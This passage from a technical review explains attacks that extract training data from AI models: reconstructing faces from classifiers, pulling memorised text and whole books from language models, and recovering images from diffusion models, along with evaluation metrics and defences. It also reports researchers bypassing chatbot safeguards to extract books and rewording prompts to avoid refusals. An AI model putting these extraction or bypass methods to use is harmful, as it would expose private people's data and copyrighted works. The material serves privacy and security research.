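These rewards are based on what training pictures tend to have in common, so a typical picture of the class that was never in the training set could satisfy them all. The 2024 paper shows rows of convincing digits and clothes but doesn't match them to individual training pictures. The 2026 paper uses SSIM to compare its outputs with training pictures, and describes the outputs as data that "closely resembles" the originals.

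High similarity is weak evidence when the training set is large, because an invented 7 will resemble at least one of several thousand real 7s. A fairer test would compare the outputs with pictures that the classifier never trained on. If the outputs match those pictures equally well, they are lookalikes rather than recovered training images. On the published evidence, the outputs are best regarded as class representatives, which is consistent with the method's name.

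### Where ordinary models differ

Most large classifiers have far too few weights to determine their training data. A network with 25 million weights might train on a million colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which contain about 150 billion numbers, or 6,000 for every weight. Only examples on the margin enter the equation, but even if just one photograph in a thousand did, there would still be six unknowns per weight. A strong prior could reduce the number of unknowns, as embeddings did for Oz and colleagues.

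Many ordinary image networks also have skip connections, and engineers often crop or flip the pictures at random during training, so the network doesn't train on one fixed set. Buzaglo and colleagues say their experiments covered neither condition. But breaking the theorem's assumptions doesn't necessarily protect a model. Haim and colleagues recovered good pictures from a network with biases in every hidden layer, which the theorem excludes, and from one trained on small batches.

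In experiments, longer training has helped the attacker. Oz and colleagues found that reconstructions from one of their classifiers began to improve after about 1,000 steps and levelled off at around 2,000, while its accuracy on new photographs was still rising. Haim and colleagues got similar results after 10,000 passes and after a million. Refael and colleagues argue that long training makes a network safer, because false training sets can lie further from the real one when the weights satisfy the equation more exactly. The experiments are a better guide to risk, because they measure whether the attack works, whereas the theory shows only that wrong answers exist. The experiments also suggest that an owner can't rely on stopping early, since the leak may appear before training is finished.

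Among ordinary uses, a small classifier trained on top of a public network comes closest to the vulnerable case. A clinic might train one on a hundred scans, with weight decay and several weights for every unknown. To reduce the risk, Oz and colleagues suggest training on more pictures, leaving out weight decay, or using a smaller classifier with no hidden layer, though the last two may reduce accuracy. With two classes and no hidden layer, the attacker gets only one weighted sum of the embeddings, as in the two-point example.

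## Text and pictures copied out of generative models

A generative model produces text or pictures, so unlike a classifier it can output a memorised training example directly. An attacker can generate many outputs and look for copies among them, without having to optimise an input. The copies can be exact, which matters for secrets such as passwords.

A language model, which generates text, works with tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training on a document minimises

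loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all the tokens before xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the token that really comes next. The loss falls towards zero as these probabilities approach 1, and the surest way to get there is to memorise the document. Models have too few weights to memorise everything they train on, but they do memorise some passages.

### Generating and filtering: the attack on GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. A model can memorise a few passages without much change in its average loss, so it can leak training text even if it hardly overfits. Many researchers had assumed that large language models would not leak, because they hardly overfit. GPT-2's average loss on its training text was only about 10% lower than on new text.

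The team generated 200,000 passages in each of three ways: from a blank start, from a blank start with more randomness in the early tokens, and from a few words of web text. They then had to find the copies. An obvious measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a passage easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(xᵢ | all the tokens before xᵢ))

Searching for low perplexity alone mostly finds text that any model would predict easily, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one phrase repeated many times. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a reference, such as the perplexity of a smaller version of GPT-2 or the text's size after compression with the program zlib. If a string of random characters has low perplexity under GPT-2 but zlib can't compress it, GPT-2 has probably memorised it.

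Finally, the researchers took 1,800 highly ranked passages, searched the web for exact matches, and had OpenAI check the passages against the training data. They confirmed 604 memorised examples, including contact details for 16 private individuals. The best combination used web text as a start and zlib as the reference, and 67 of the 100 passages it picked were memorised. With a blank start and perplexity alone, only 9 of 100 were memorised.

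The 604 examples are a minimum, because the count depends on how much text the attacker generates and checks. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a much larger test on GPT-Neo 6B. That model's training data are public, so a program could check the output against them. One billion tokens of output contained 591,475 different 50-token sequences from the training data. Generating 500 times as much text raised the number to over 30 million.

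### The probability of a verbatim copy

Random generation can miss a memorised passage because the model never happens to begin it. Researchers who have the training data can test each passage directly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if the model outputs it exactly when given the k tokens that precede it in the training data. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes the number when given the first four words. The usual test gives the model a prefix of 50 tokens and checks whether it reproduces the next 50, which is roughly 25 to 40 words.

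In this test, the model always chooses the most probable next token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Many real services instead choose at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculate the probability that the model continues a prefix verbatim:

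p = product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the continuation

chance of at least one copy in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, then p = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and an attacker needs about 450 tries for a 90% chance of a copy. If each token has a probability of 0.99, p is about 60% and three tries are enough. In both cases the correct token is always the most probable one, so the greedy test succeeds and doesn't reveal how much the risk differs.

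The greedy test can also miss a passage that is easy to extract. Hayes and colleagues found one in which a single correct token was the model's second choice. Greedy decoding went wrong at that token, but random sampling reproduced the whole passage 16% of the time. They also tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while sampling could extract up to 9%, given enough tries. Lucky guesses explain little of this result, because even a very large number of tries produced matches for less than 1% of emails from another collection, which the model had not trained on.

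A limit on queries would protect many of these emails. If an attacker wants at least a 50% chance of extracting each email, sampling extracts more of them than the greedy test only after 17 tries. But an attacker who can check guesses, for example by testing a card number, needs only one correct answer among many wrong ones.

### Repetition, size and context

Carlini and colleagues measured what increases memorisation in the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Passages that appeared only a few times in the Pile were rarely extractable, and the extractable share rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. A model with ten times as many weights reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages. The researchers deliberately over-represented repeated text in these passages, so the percentages are far higher than for the Pile as a whole.

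To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Longer prompts also extract more memorised text. The largest model reproduced 33% of the test passages when prompted with 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when prompted with 450. Some memorised text is therefore hard to extract without already having much of the document. This protects the owner against strangers, but a test with short prompts will miss part of what the model has memorised.

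*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms the effects of repetition and size, and adds that models memorise complex passages less often than simple ones when the passages appear only a few times in the training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more in those with less training text.

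These results don't contradict Feldman's argument that a model needs to memorise rare examples, because his measure concerns labels, not verbatim copies. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces verbatim copying but doesn't end it. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents before training GPT-2, and some of the personal details that the model leaked came from just a few documents.

### Photographs from image generators

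During training, a diffusion model usually uses a picture's caption to help remove noise from the picture. If one picture appears many times with the same caption, the model can reduce its loss by reproducing that picture whenever it is given that caption.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an attack on Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million pictures. That is fewer than six weights per picture, while a 512 × 512 pixel picture contains 786,432 numbers. The model can store at most a tiny fraction of its training pictures exactly, so the attacker has to find the ones it stored.

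The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training pictures and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million in all. A diffusion model normally produces different pictures from the same caption when it starts from different random noise, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the repeated image as a probable copy of a training picture. They compared the images tile by tile because unrelated pictures with the same grey background can seem similar when compared whole.

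"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports extracting near-identical copies of over a hundred training pictures from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen combined, including company logos and photographs of individual people. The total across all the models attacked was more than a thousand. In separate tests on small colour pictures, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as generative adversarial networks.

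A hundred pictures is very few, especially since the search covered the captions most likely to produce copies. But the researchers used a strict standard for a copy. Stable Diffusion can also draw a recognisable Barack Obama that matches no particular training photograph, and they did not count this. Such a picture is closer to a class representative, but one of a private person could still harm them.

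### Whole books from open models

Average extraction rates are also low for text, but they can hide near-complete memorisation of individual books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sequences from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Companies facing copyright suits have cited low average rates as evidence that memorisation is a rare bug.

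The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books. At every tenth character in each book, they gave the model the next 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the following 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. The table uses stricter thresholds and compares the first *Harry Potter* book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta.

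| Model and book | Share with probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 91% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it a model will memorise. The heavily memorised books tend to be popular, probably because other websites quote them. Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim* in how much can be extracted, at least with short prefixes. With 800-token prefixes, the share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that the researchers could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12% to nearly 80%.

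These passages are unlikely to be coincidences. When Cooper and colleagues ran the test on a novel published after Llama's training, they found only the copyright notice and some popular quotations. Every other passage had a probability at least a trillion times lower than their threshold.

This method would be useless for piracy because it requires half of the book's text to extract the other half. So the researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and fed its own output back to it, adding chapter headings where it stopped. It produced the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

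### Books from commercial chatbots

Commercial models are harder to test because their makers train them to refuse some requests and often filter their output, and because outsiders can't calculate token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short opening passage and then repeatedly asked the model to continue. They counted only words in near-verbatim passages that had at least 100 matching words and appeared in the same order as in the book. The table shows the results for the same *Harry Potter* book.

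| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two. They also chose different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than they could extract.

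*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract here too. The team tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama had memorised them heavily, yet most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

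### What fine-tuning leaks

Few companies train a large generative model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a small set of their own data. Fine-tuning can make text from the original training data easier to extract and can also expose the company's own data. Researchers have to test these two risks separately.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books from their original training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid because it counts any run of five matching words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could match some phrases by rearranging words from the prompt.

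Cooper helped to develop rival measurements, but his objections can easily be checked against the paper's own results. In 24 of its 243 tests, reported coverage was 20% to 51%, although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words in a row. The paper also lacks a test on books that the models had never trained on, which would show how much coverage arises without memorisation. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as genuine. He also agrees that fine-tuning can reveal earlier training data, and points to an experiment that used it to extract parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

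There is less evidence about the company's own data, and the results depend on how the model is fine-tuned. Many companies use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that language models tuned with LoRA were highly resistant to extraction of the fine-tuning data, even under a looser definition of a copy. This is reassuring for a company that uses LoRA to tune an assistant on its internal documents, but the finding does not cover models whose owners retrain every weight.

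Image generators seem to be more exposed. People often fine-tune one on a few of their own pictures and share the weights online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents an attack that extracts training pictures from these models. Safeguards that act only during generation do not weaken the attack, because the attacker has the weights and can run the model without them.

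Diffusion language models, a newer type of language model, can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, so an attacker can work backwards from the end of a document as well as forwards from its beginning. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests whether someone who knows a model's reply in a fine-tuning example can recover the private prompt that came before it.

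The attack on GPT-2 suggests a further risk for fine-tuned models. The attacker needed a reference model that had not memorised the same text, and when a company fine-tunes a public model, the original is an excellent reference. Any passage that the tuned model predicts much more easily than the original does is likely to come from the company's data. The company can make the same comparison before release, and more thoroughly than an attacker, because it has every record and can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce each one verbatim with a single pass per record.

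## Do the reconstructed faces show the right person? A retest of 27 attacks

A reconstructed face rarely matches any photograph exactly, so researchers can't check it like text copied out of a language model, which a program can compare word for word with the training data. Most use a second classifier to decide whether the face shows the right person, but there is now good evidence that this classifier accepts many faces that people would reject.

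### The standard measures

The usual measure is attack accuracy, which Peng and colleagues describe as an automated proxy for human evaluation. It is the share of reconstructed images that a separate evaluation classifier labels as the intended person. This classifier is trained on the same private photographs as the target model, also to name the people in them. The idea is that a different model should not label an image as that person if the image merely exploits a quirk of the target model.

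Many papers also report a nearest-neighbour distance, such as the distance from each PPA reconstruction to the closest photograph of the real person. A smaller distance means a closer match, but the result depends heavily on which network supplies the features. In one comparison in *MIBench*, Qiu and colleagues used features from the evaluation classifier and report an average distance of 127 for a label-only attack called LOKT and 263 for IF-GMI. With features from FaceNet, which gives distances on a different scale, the order reversed, with 1.12 for LOKT and 0.71 for IF-GMI.

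The Fréchet distance compares all the reconstructions, as a group, with all the private photographs. A general-purpose image network supplies the features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each group's features:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

With one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Swapping Anna's reconstructions with Ben's would not change it, so it measures how realistic and varied the whole set is, but not whether each picture shows the right person.

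Fréchet distance can also be a misleading measure of realism. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten attacks. One produced images that were clearly faces but had a Fréchet distance of 358. DeepInversion, which searches over pixels using statistics stored in the target model, had a better (lower) distance of 235, although some of its images showed very little. Attack accuracy had a similar problem, because the evaluation classifier gave confidence scores above 0.9 to some images that looked like random noise.

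### How a wrong face can pass

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that such mistakes are common and have a systematic cause. The search rewards any face that the target model scores highly as Anna, and some of those faces look nothing like her.

Let T be the target model, x a real photograph of Anna and x′ a reconstruction, and let "oracle" stand for an ideal observer who is always right. The reconstruction is a false positive if

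T(x′) = T(x), but oracle(x′) ≠ oracle(x)

This is also the definition of a Type I adversarial example, an input that differs so much from the original that it shows something else, although the model's answer stays the same. In the better-known Type II adversarial examples, a change too small for people to notice makes the model give a different answer.

The shared definition doesn't prove much, because any wrongly accepted face would satisfy it. The argument depends more on transfer, the tendency of images that fool one model to often fool others trained on similar data for the same task. The evaluation classifier shares both its data and its task with the target model, so it can catch errors specific to the target model, but not those caused by features that mislead both.

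To test this, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not show the target person and ran them through evaluation classifiers. For comparison, they took the same number of ordinary photographs of other people from FFHQ and gave each a random name from the private training set.

| Attack and private data | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions it accepted | Unrelated photographs it accepted |
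|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The failed reconstructions contain something that both models associate with the target person. The comparison can't show whether this is a meaningless pattern or a partial likeness, such as Anna's brow and hairline on an otherwise different face. A partial likeness could be enough for the classifier to label the image as Anna, because it has to assign every image to one of the people in its training data and has no "none of these" option.

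Random photographs with random names are also a very easy test, because guessing among 530 actors would match about 0.2% of them. A harder test would use photographs of real strangers whom the target model confidently labels as Anna. An attacker can find these by running a public collection through the model, as PLG-MI does. If the evaluation classifier also labelled most of these strangers as Anna, partial likeness would be the more natural explanation.

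The test also depends on the oracle that labeled the reconstructions as failures. The paper does not name this oracle, but most of its additional results for this test are identical to figures based on a language model's answers. Ho and colleagues propose this model as a better judge.

### A language model as the judge

The proposed judge is a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text and has not been trained specifically to distinguish the people in the private set. Ho and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each query, they showed it one reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target person and asked whether the reconstruction depicted the same person. They instructed Gemini to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

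On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of pairs showing the same person and 4% of pairs showing different people. On CelebA, the figures were 95% and 8%. Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs of random strangers, since even a failed one may look somewhat like the target. The researchers therefore had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions from five attacks, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini answered yes for 95% of the faces that people accepted and 23% of those they rejected.

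These percentages imply that people accepted 62 of the 215 faces and Gemini accepted 94. People had therefore rejected more than a third of the faces that Gemini accepted. In a second comparison with human judgments, Gemini's false-positive rate was 15% and the standard measure's was 44%. Gemini is more reliable than the standard measure, but it accepts more faces than people do, so its estimates of how often attacks succeed may still be too high.

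### Results of the retest

The retest covered 27 combinations of attack, target model and public data. Four involved models with defences, and the table shows seven of the 23 without defences. The false-positive rate is the share of the faces that Gemini rejected which the evaluation classifier accepted.

| Attack and target model | Public data | Classifier accepted | Gemini accepted | False-positive rate |
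|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-18 on FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91% | 28% | 90% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 on FaceScrub | FFHQ | 96% | 34% | 95% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18 on FaceScrub | Art portraits | 73% | 2% | 72% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 on CelebA | CelebA | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 on CelebA | FFHQ | 89% | 48% | 88% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 on CelebA | CelebA | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| KED-MI, VGG16 on CelebA | FFHQ | 42% | 38% | 41% |

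False-positive rates ranged from 41% to 99% for models without defences and from 15% to 41% for those with them. Although the attack with the 99% rate had the classifier accepting nearly every wrong face, Gemini accepted 74% of all its faces, so only about a quarter of the classifier's acceptances were wrong. For PPA on the ResNet-18, about 70% were wrong.

More worryingly, the classifier hardly distinguished good faces from bad ones. For PPA on the ResNet-18, it accepted 95% of the faces that Gemini accepted and 90% of those that Gemini rejected. This gap was under ten percentage points in 21 of the 22 tests on face recognisers without defences. Even for KED-MI with CelebA, where their overall acceptance rates were close (73% and 70%), the classifier and Gemini often accepted different faces.

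Random answers from Gemini would produce the same pattern, so the case against the standard measure depends on the check against people, where Gemini's answers clearly were not random. That check also suggests the problem may be smaller than the Gemini-based tests indicate. With people as the reference, the classifier's false-positive rate was 44%, lower than in all but one of the tests on undefended models that used Gemini as the reference. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the samples differed and the main human check excluded faces that people disagreed about.

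The attacks still work. With FFHQ or CelebA as the public data, Gemini accepted 27% to 80% of the faces reconstructed from undefended models, far more than the 4% to 8% of real strangers it wrongly accepted. But some widely praised results look much weaker. Gemini accepted only 1.6% of the faces IF-GMI reconstructed with a generator trained on art, although high attack accuracy in that setting was IF-GMI's main advantage. The faces' painted look may have affected Gemini's answers, since its instructions did not mention it.

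The choice of judge can also change which model seems safer. PPA's attack accuracy was 12 points lower on a MaxViT than on the ResNet-18, but Gemini accepted slightly more of the MaxViT faces. The two judges were closer on dogs, at 82% for the classifier and 75% for Gemini. Each class there is a breed, so an image of any typical dog of that breed counts as a match.

### Weaknesses of the new judge

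Some language models refuse to compare faces. ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the queries about real photographs. When Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, refusals fell to 1–2%, and ChatGPT-5 performed about as well as Gemini. But a provider could change its rules at any time, and a later team might not be able to repeat the test. Each query also sends private training photographs to an outside company, which a hospital or employer might not be allowed to do. A model with downloadable weights, such as Qwen2.5VL, would avoid this. Qwen2.5VL correctly matched 89% of real pairs.

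Three versions of the question gave an average success rate of 29%, with a standard deviation of about three points, so wording made a modest difference. Changing the reference photographs moved the result by less than one point, and Gemini 2.5 gave nearly the same result as Gemini 2.0. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between 28% and 91%. But all three questions asked for the same yes-or-no decision in similar words, and a question about degrees of resemblance might give a different result.

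A bigger concern is that the faces in FaceScrub and CelebA are those of celebrities, and Gemini has probably trained on many photographs of them. It may be worse at comparing faces it has never seen, which matter most for privacy. Testing it on volunteers whose photographs are not online would help settle this.

A language model used as a judge can also be fooled. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) shows that imperceptible changes to an image can inflate the scores such judges give. The attacks in the retest were not designed to fool Gemini, but researchers might start tuning their attacks to it if it became the standard judge.

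A face verifier, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, is another possible judge. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses two of them to check faces rebuilt from the lists of numbers that face-recognition systems store. Each verifier turns the reconstruction and the real photograph into lists a and b, and the attack succeeds if

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) ≥ threshold

The researchers set the threshold beforehand using other photographs, at about 0.11 for both verifiers. A verifier always returns a result, and its error rate on real faces is easy to measure. But it is still a face recogniser, so some misleading features might transfer to it too.

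Even two versions of the same evaluation classifier can give the same images very different scores. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, PPA scored 82% on an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, but the same images scored only 46% with an evaluation classifier trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. When the target model had also been trained that way, switching to this evaluation classifier raised the score from 43% to 90%. The standard measure can therefore be too low as well as too high, and testing with a fixed attack can understate the leak further if an attack adapted to the model would do better.

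### Which faces people chose

Qiu and colleagues asked 160 participants to judge reconstructions of 60 people from FaceScrub, made with FFHQ as the public data. For each person, participants saw five private photographs and picked the three reconstructions that looked most like that person. The table compares their choices with attack accuracy in the same setting. It includes the white-box version of Mirror, another attack that searches inside a StyleGAN generator.

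| Attack | Attack accuracy | Rate at which participants selected it |
|---|---|---|
| PPA | 91.3% | 56.4% |
| Mirror | 34.8% | 49.3% |
| IF-GMI | 81.5% | 41.9% |
| PLG-MI | 92.6% | 32.6% |
| KED-MI | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| GMI with LOMMA | 73.5% | 7.4% |
| GMI | 7.3% | 3.5% |

PLG-MI had the highest attack accuracy, but participants preferred three other attacks, including Mirror, whose attack accuracy was far lower. GMI with LOMMA had nearly three times the attack accuracy of KED-MI, yet participants chose it slightly less often.

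The selection rates only compare the attacks with each other. Participants had to pick three faces even if none looked like the person, so PPA's 56.4% does not mean that 56.4% of its faces were recognisable. Participants may also have preferred sharp pictures, since the three most popular attacks all use StyleGAN generators. But sharpness can't be the whole explanation, because the black-box attack C2FMI also uses a StyleGAN generator and had almost the same Fréchet distance as PPA, yet participants selected it only 6.6% of the time.

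### How to read an attack accuracy figure

An attack accuracy of 90% means that a classifier trained to tell these particular people apart put 90% of the reconstructions in the intended class, not that 90% of the people are recognisable. A large difference between two attacks is informative when the target model, public data and evaluation classifier are the same and a different kind of evaluation supports it. Small differences near 100% are barely informative.

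The figure is also a share of images, so it doesn't show how many people are at risk. If 28% of PPA's faces are good, nearly everyone could have some good ones, or most of them could belong to a minority of people whose faces are easy to reconstruct. An attacker who makes 50 faces of Anna may have several good likenesses but no real photograph to identify them by. Papers would be more useful if they also reported the share of people for whom most reconstructions pass.

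### What would show that a training photograph came back

Even a perfect likeness would not show that the attack had recovered a training photograph. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) deleted about 98% of the pixels in every FaceScrub photograph before training a ResNet-152 on what was left. PPA's attack accuracy was still 59%, compared with 63% for a similarly accurate model trained on whole photographs. The model never received most of the pixels, so the generator must have filled in much of each face.

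They also trained a network on the same photographs with the names shuffled, which forced it to memorise them. The network labelled 99.6% of its training photographs correctly and almost no new ones, yet PPA's reconstructions from it were much further from the training photographs than reconstructions from an ordinary model. Each name now covered many different people, so there was no single likeness to find. PPA's success therefore doesn't measure memorisation, though other attacks might still recover photographs from such a network.

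As with TLDR, comparing the reconstructions with photographs that the model never trained on would give better evidence. Researchers could train one model on half of Anna's photographs and a second model on the rest. If the attack recovers training photographs, each model's reconstructions should be closer to the half that model trained on.

Wen and colleagues add two useful rules. The attacker must choose the best reconstructions without looking at the private data, and researchers should report coverage as well as distance:

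coverage = number of different training images that are the closest match for some reconstruction / number of training images

In a test on 20,000 CelebA photographs, KED-MI produced as many reconstructions as there were photographs, but its coverage was only 19%. The closest matches had an average structural similarity of only 0.17, where 1 means identical. None of the ten attacks recovered its target model's training set exactly.

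A planted marker can provide more direct evidence. Wen and colleagues added a black square to the corner of some training images, and both GMI and DeepInversion clearly reproduced it. Since many images shared the square, this shows that the attacks recovered a common pattern, but not any one image. A stricter test would put a different random marker on a single photograph of each person. If Anna's marker then appeared in her reconstruction, it could only have come from that photograph.

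## Nine defences retested against attackers who adapt

A low attack accuracy can mean that a model leaks little, or only that the attack did not suit the model. In most tests of defences, researchers can't tell which is true, because they run the attack with settings chosen for unprotected models. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026), Smith, Torp and Breuer adjusted the attack and retested nine defences, eight of them practical and one an experimental training method.

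### How the defences work

Mutual information regularisation, or MID, limits how much a model's output reveals about its input. *Rank Matters* (2024) gives its training loss as

loss = cross-entropy + λ × I(X; Ŷ)

where I(X; Ŷ) is the mutual information between input and output, a measure of how far the output narrows down the input. Naming one of 530 equally common people takes about nine bits of information, so a heavy penalty costs accuracy. Engineers can't compute the term directly. They add a layer that produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for each feature, pass on a random draw, and penalise ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), the expression that also keeps VMI's distribution wide. It is zero when a feature is pure noise. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020) tested MID against the attacks of its time, including GMI.

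*Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (2022) presents BiDO, which uses a penalty to make the network's internal features depend less on the input and a reward to make them depend more on the correct label. Ideally, the features then keep what identifies Anna and lose the rest of the photograph.

MIDRE has a similar aim but changes the training photographs instead of the loss. It erases a random part of them, so the model trains on fewer complete faces. Zhou and colleagues classify it as a data-centric defence and report that combining it with defences such as BiDO lowers attack accuracy further.

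TL-DMI, the defence from *Model Inversion Robustness* (2024), restricts which layers learn from private data. The engineer first trains the network on other data, then freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. Measurements on trained networks had suggested that the early layers matter more for inversion and the last ones more for classification.

Negative label smoothing, or NegLS, disturbs the attacker's gradients. Ordinary training aims for a confidence of 1 for Anna and 0 for everyone else. With a smoothing factor of −0.05 and 530 people, the targets become about 1.05 for Anna and −0.0001 for each of the others. No model can reach these targets, so training keeps making the model more confident, and its scores become less useful for guiding PPA's search. RoLSS also aims to disturb the gradients, but does so by removing the skip connection in the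 network's last stage, because skip connections carry gradients back towards the input. A variant, RoLSS-SSF, only weakens the connection.

*Trap-MID* (2024) describes a decoy. The engineer trains the model to answer "Anna" whenever a picture contains a certain faint pattern, with a different pattern for each person. An attacker who searches for a high score should then find the pattern instead of Anna's face, because the pattern is easier to find.

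### Two changes to the attack

Smith and colleagues kept the trained models and the face generator fixed and changed only PPA's learning rate and loss. They raised the initial learning rate, which sets the size of each step, from 0.005 to 0.05, since larger steps can carry the search past places where a defence would trap it. They also replaced the Poincaré loss, in one version with plain cross-entropy and in another with cross-entropy and negative label smoothing. Plain cross-entropy stalls at high confidence, which is why PPA had dropped it. With a smoothing factor of −0.05, however, its gradient with respect to Anna's logit is approximately

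confidence for Anna − 1.05

and stays near −0.05 even at full confidence. The device that protects a model in NegLS therefore helps the attacker here.

The table shows results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. The last column gives the highest accuracy reached by the standard attack or either of the two new versions.

| Defence | Model's accuracy on new photographs | Standard PPA | Strongest version |
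|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Negative label smoothing was one of the weaker defences in the retest, though it had earlier looked like the best. Its inventors, who also worked on PPA, had tried a higher learning rate and cross-entropy separately, but not together. Trap-MID leaked more when retested than an undefended model does under the standard attack. Its decoys had already failed against some attacks in the original paper. In tests of two variants there, GMI scored close to zero, but GMI with LOMMA scored about 40% and another attack about 90%.

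Choosing the best of three attacks could exaggerate the gains, because a real attacker has no evaluation classifier to tell which attack works best. This makes little difference here because the version with negative smoothing beat the standard attack on all nine models, so an attacker could use it every time.

A defence should be compared with an undefended model under the same attack, and by that measure most of the defences still help. NegLS lowered attack accuracy from 97% to 69%, and TL-DMI lowered it to 46% but also reduced the model's own accuracy by five points. The benefit varies with the data. On CelebA, the strongest attack scored 78% against MID and only 70% against the undefended model. NegLS did much better there, limiting the attack to 36%. RoLSS limited attack accuracy to 7%, but a model that recognises faces poorly has less to leak, and this one named only 54% of new photographs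 correctly, compared with 85% for the undefended model.

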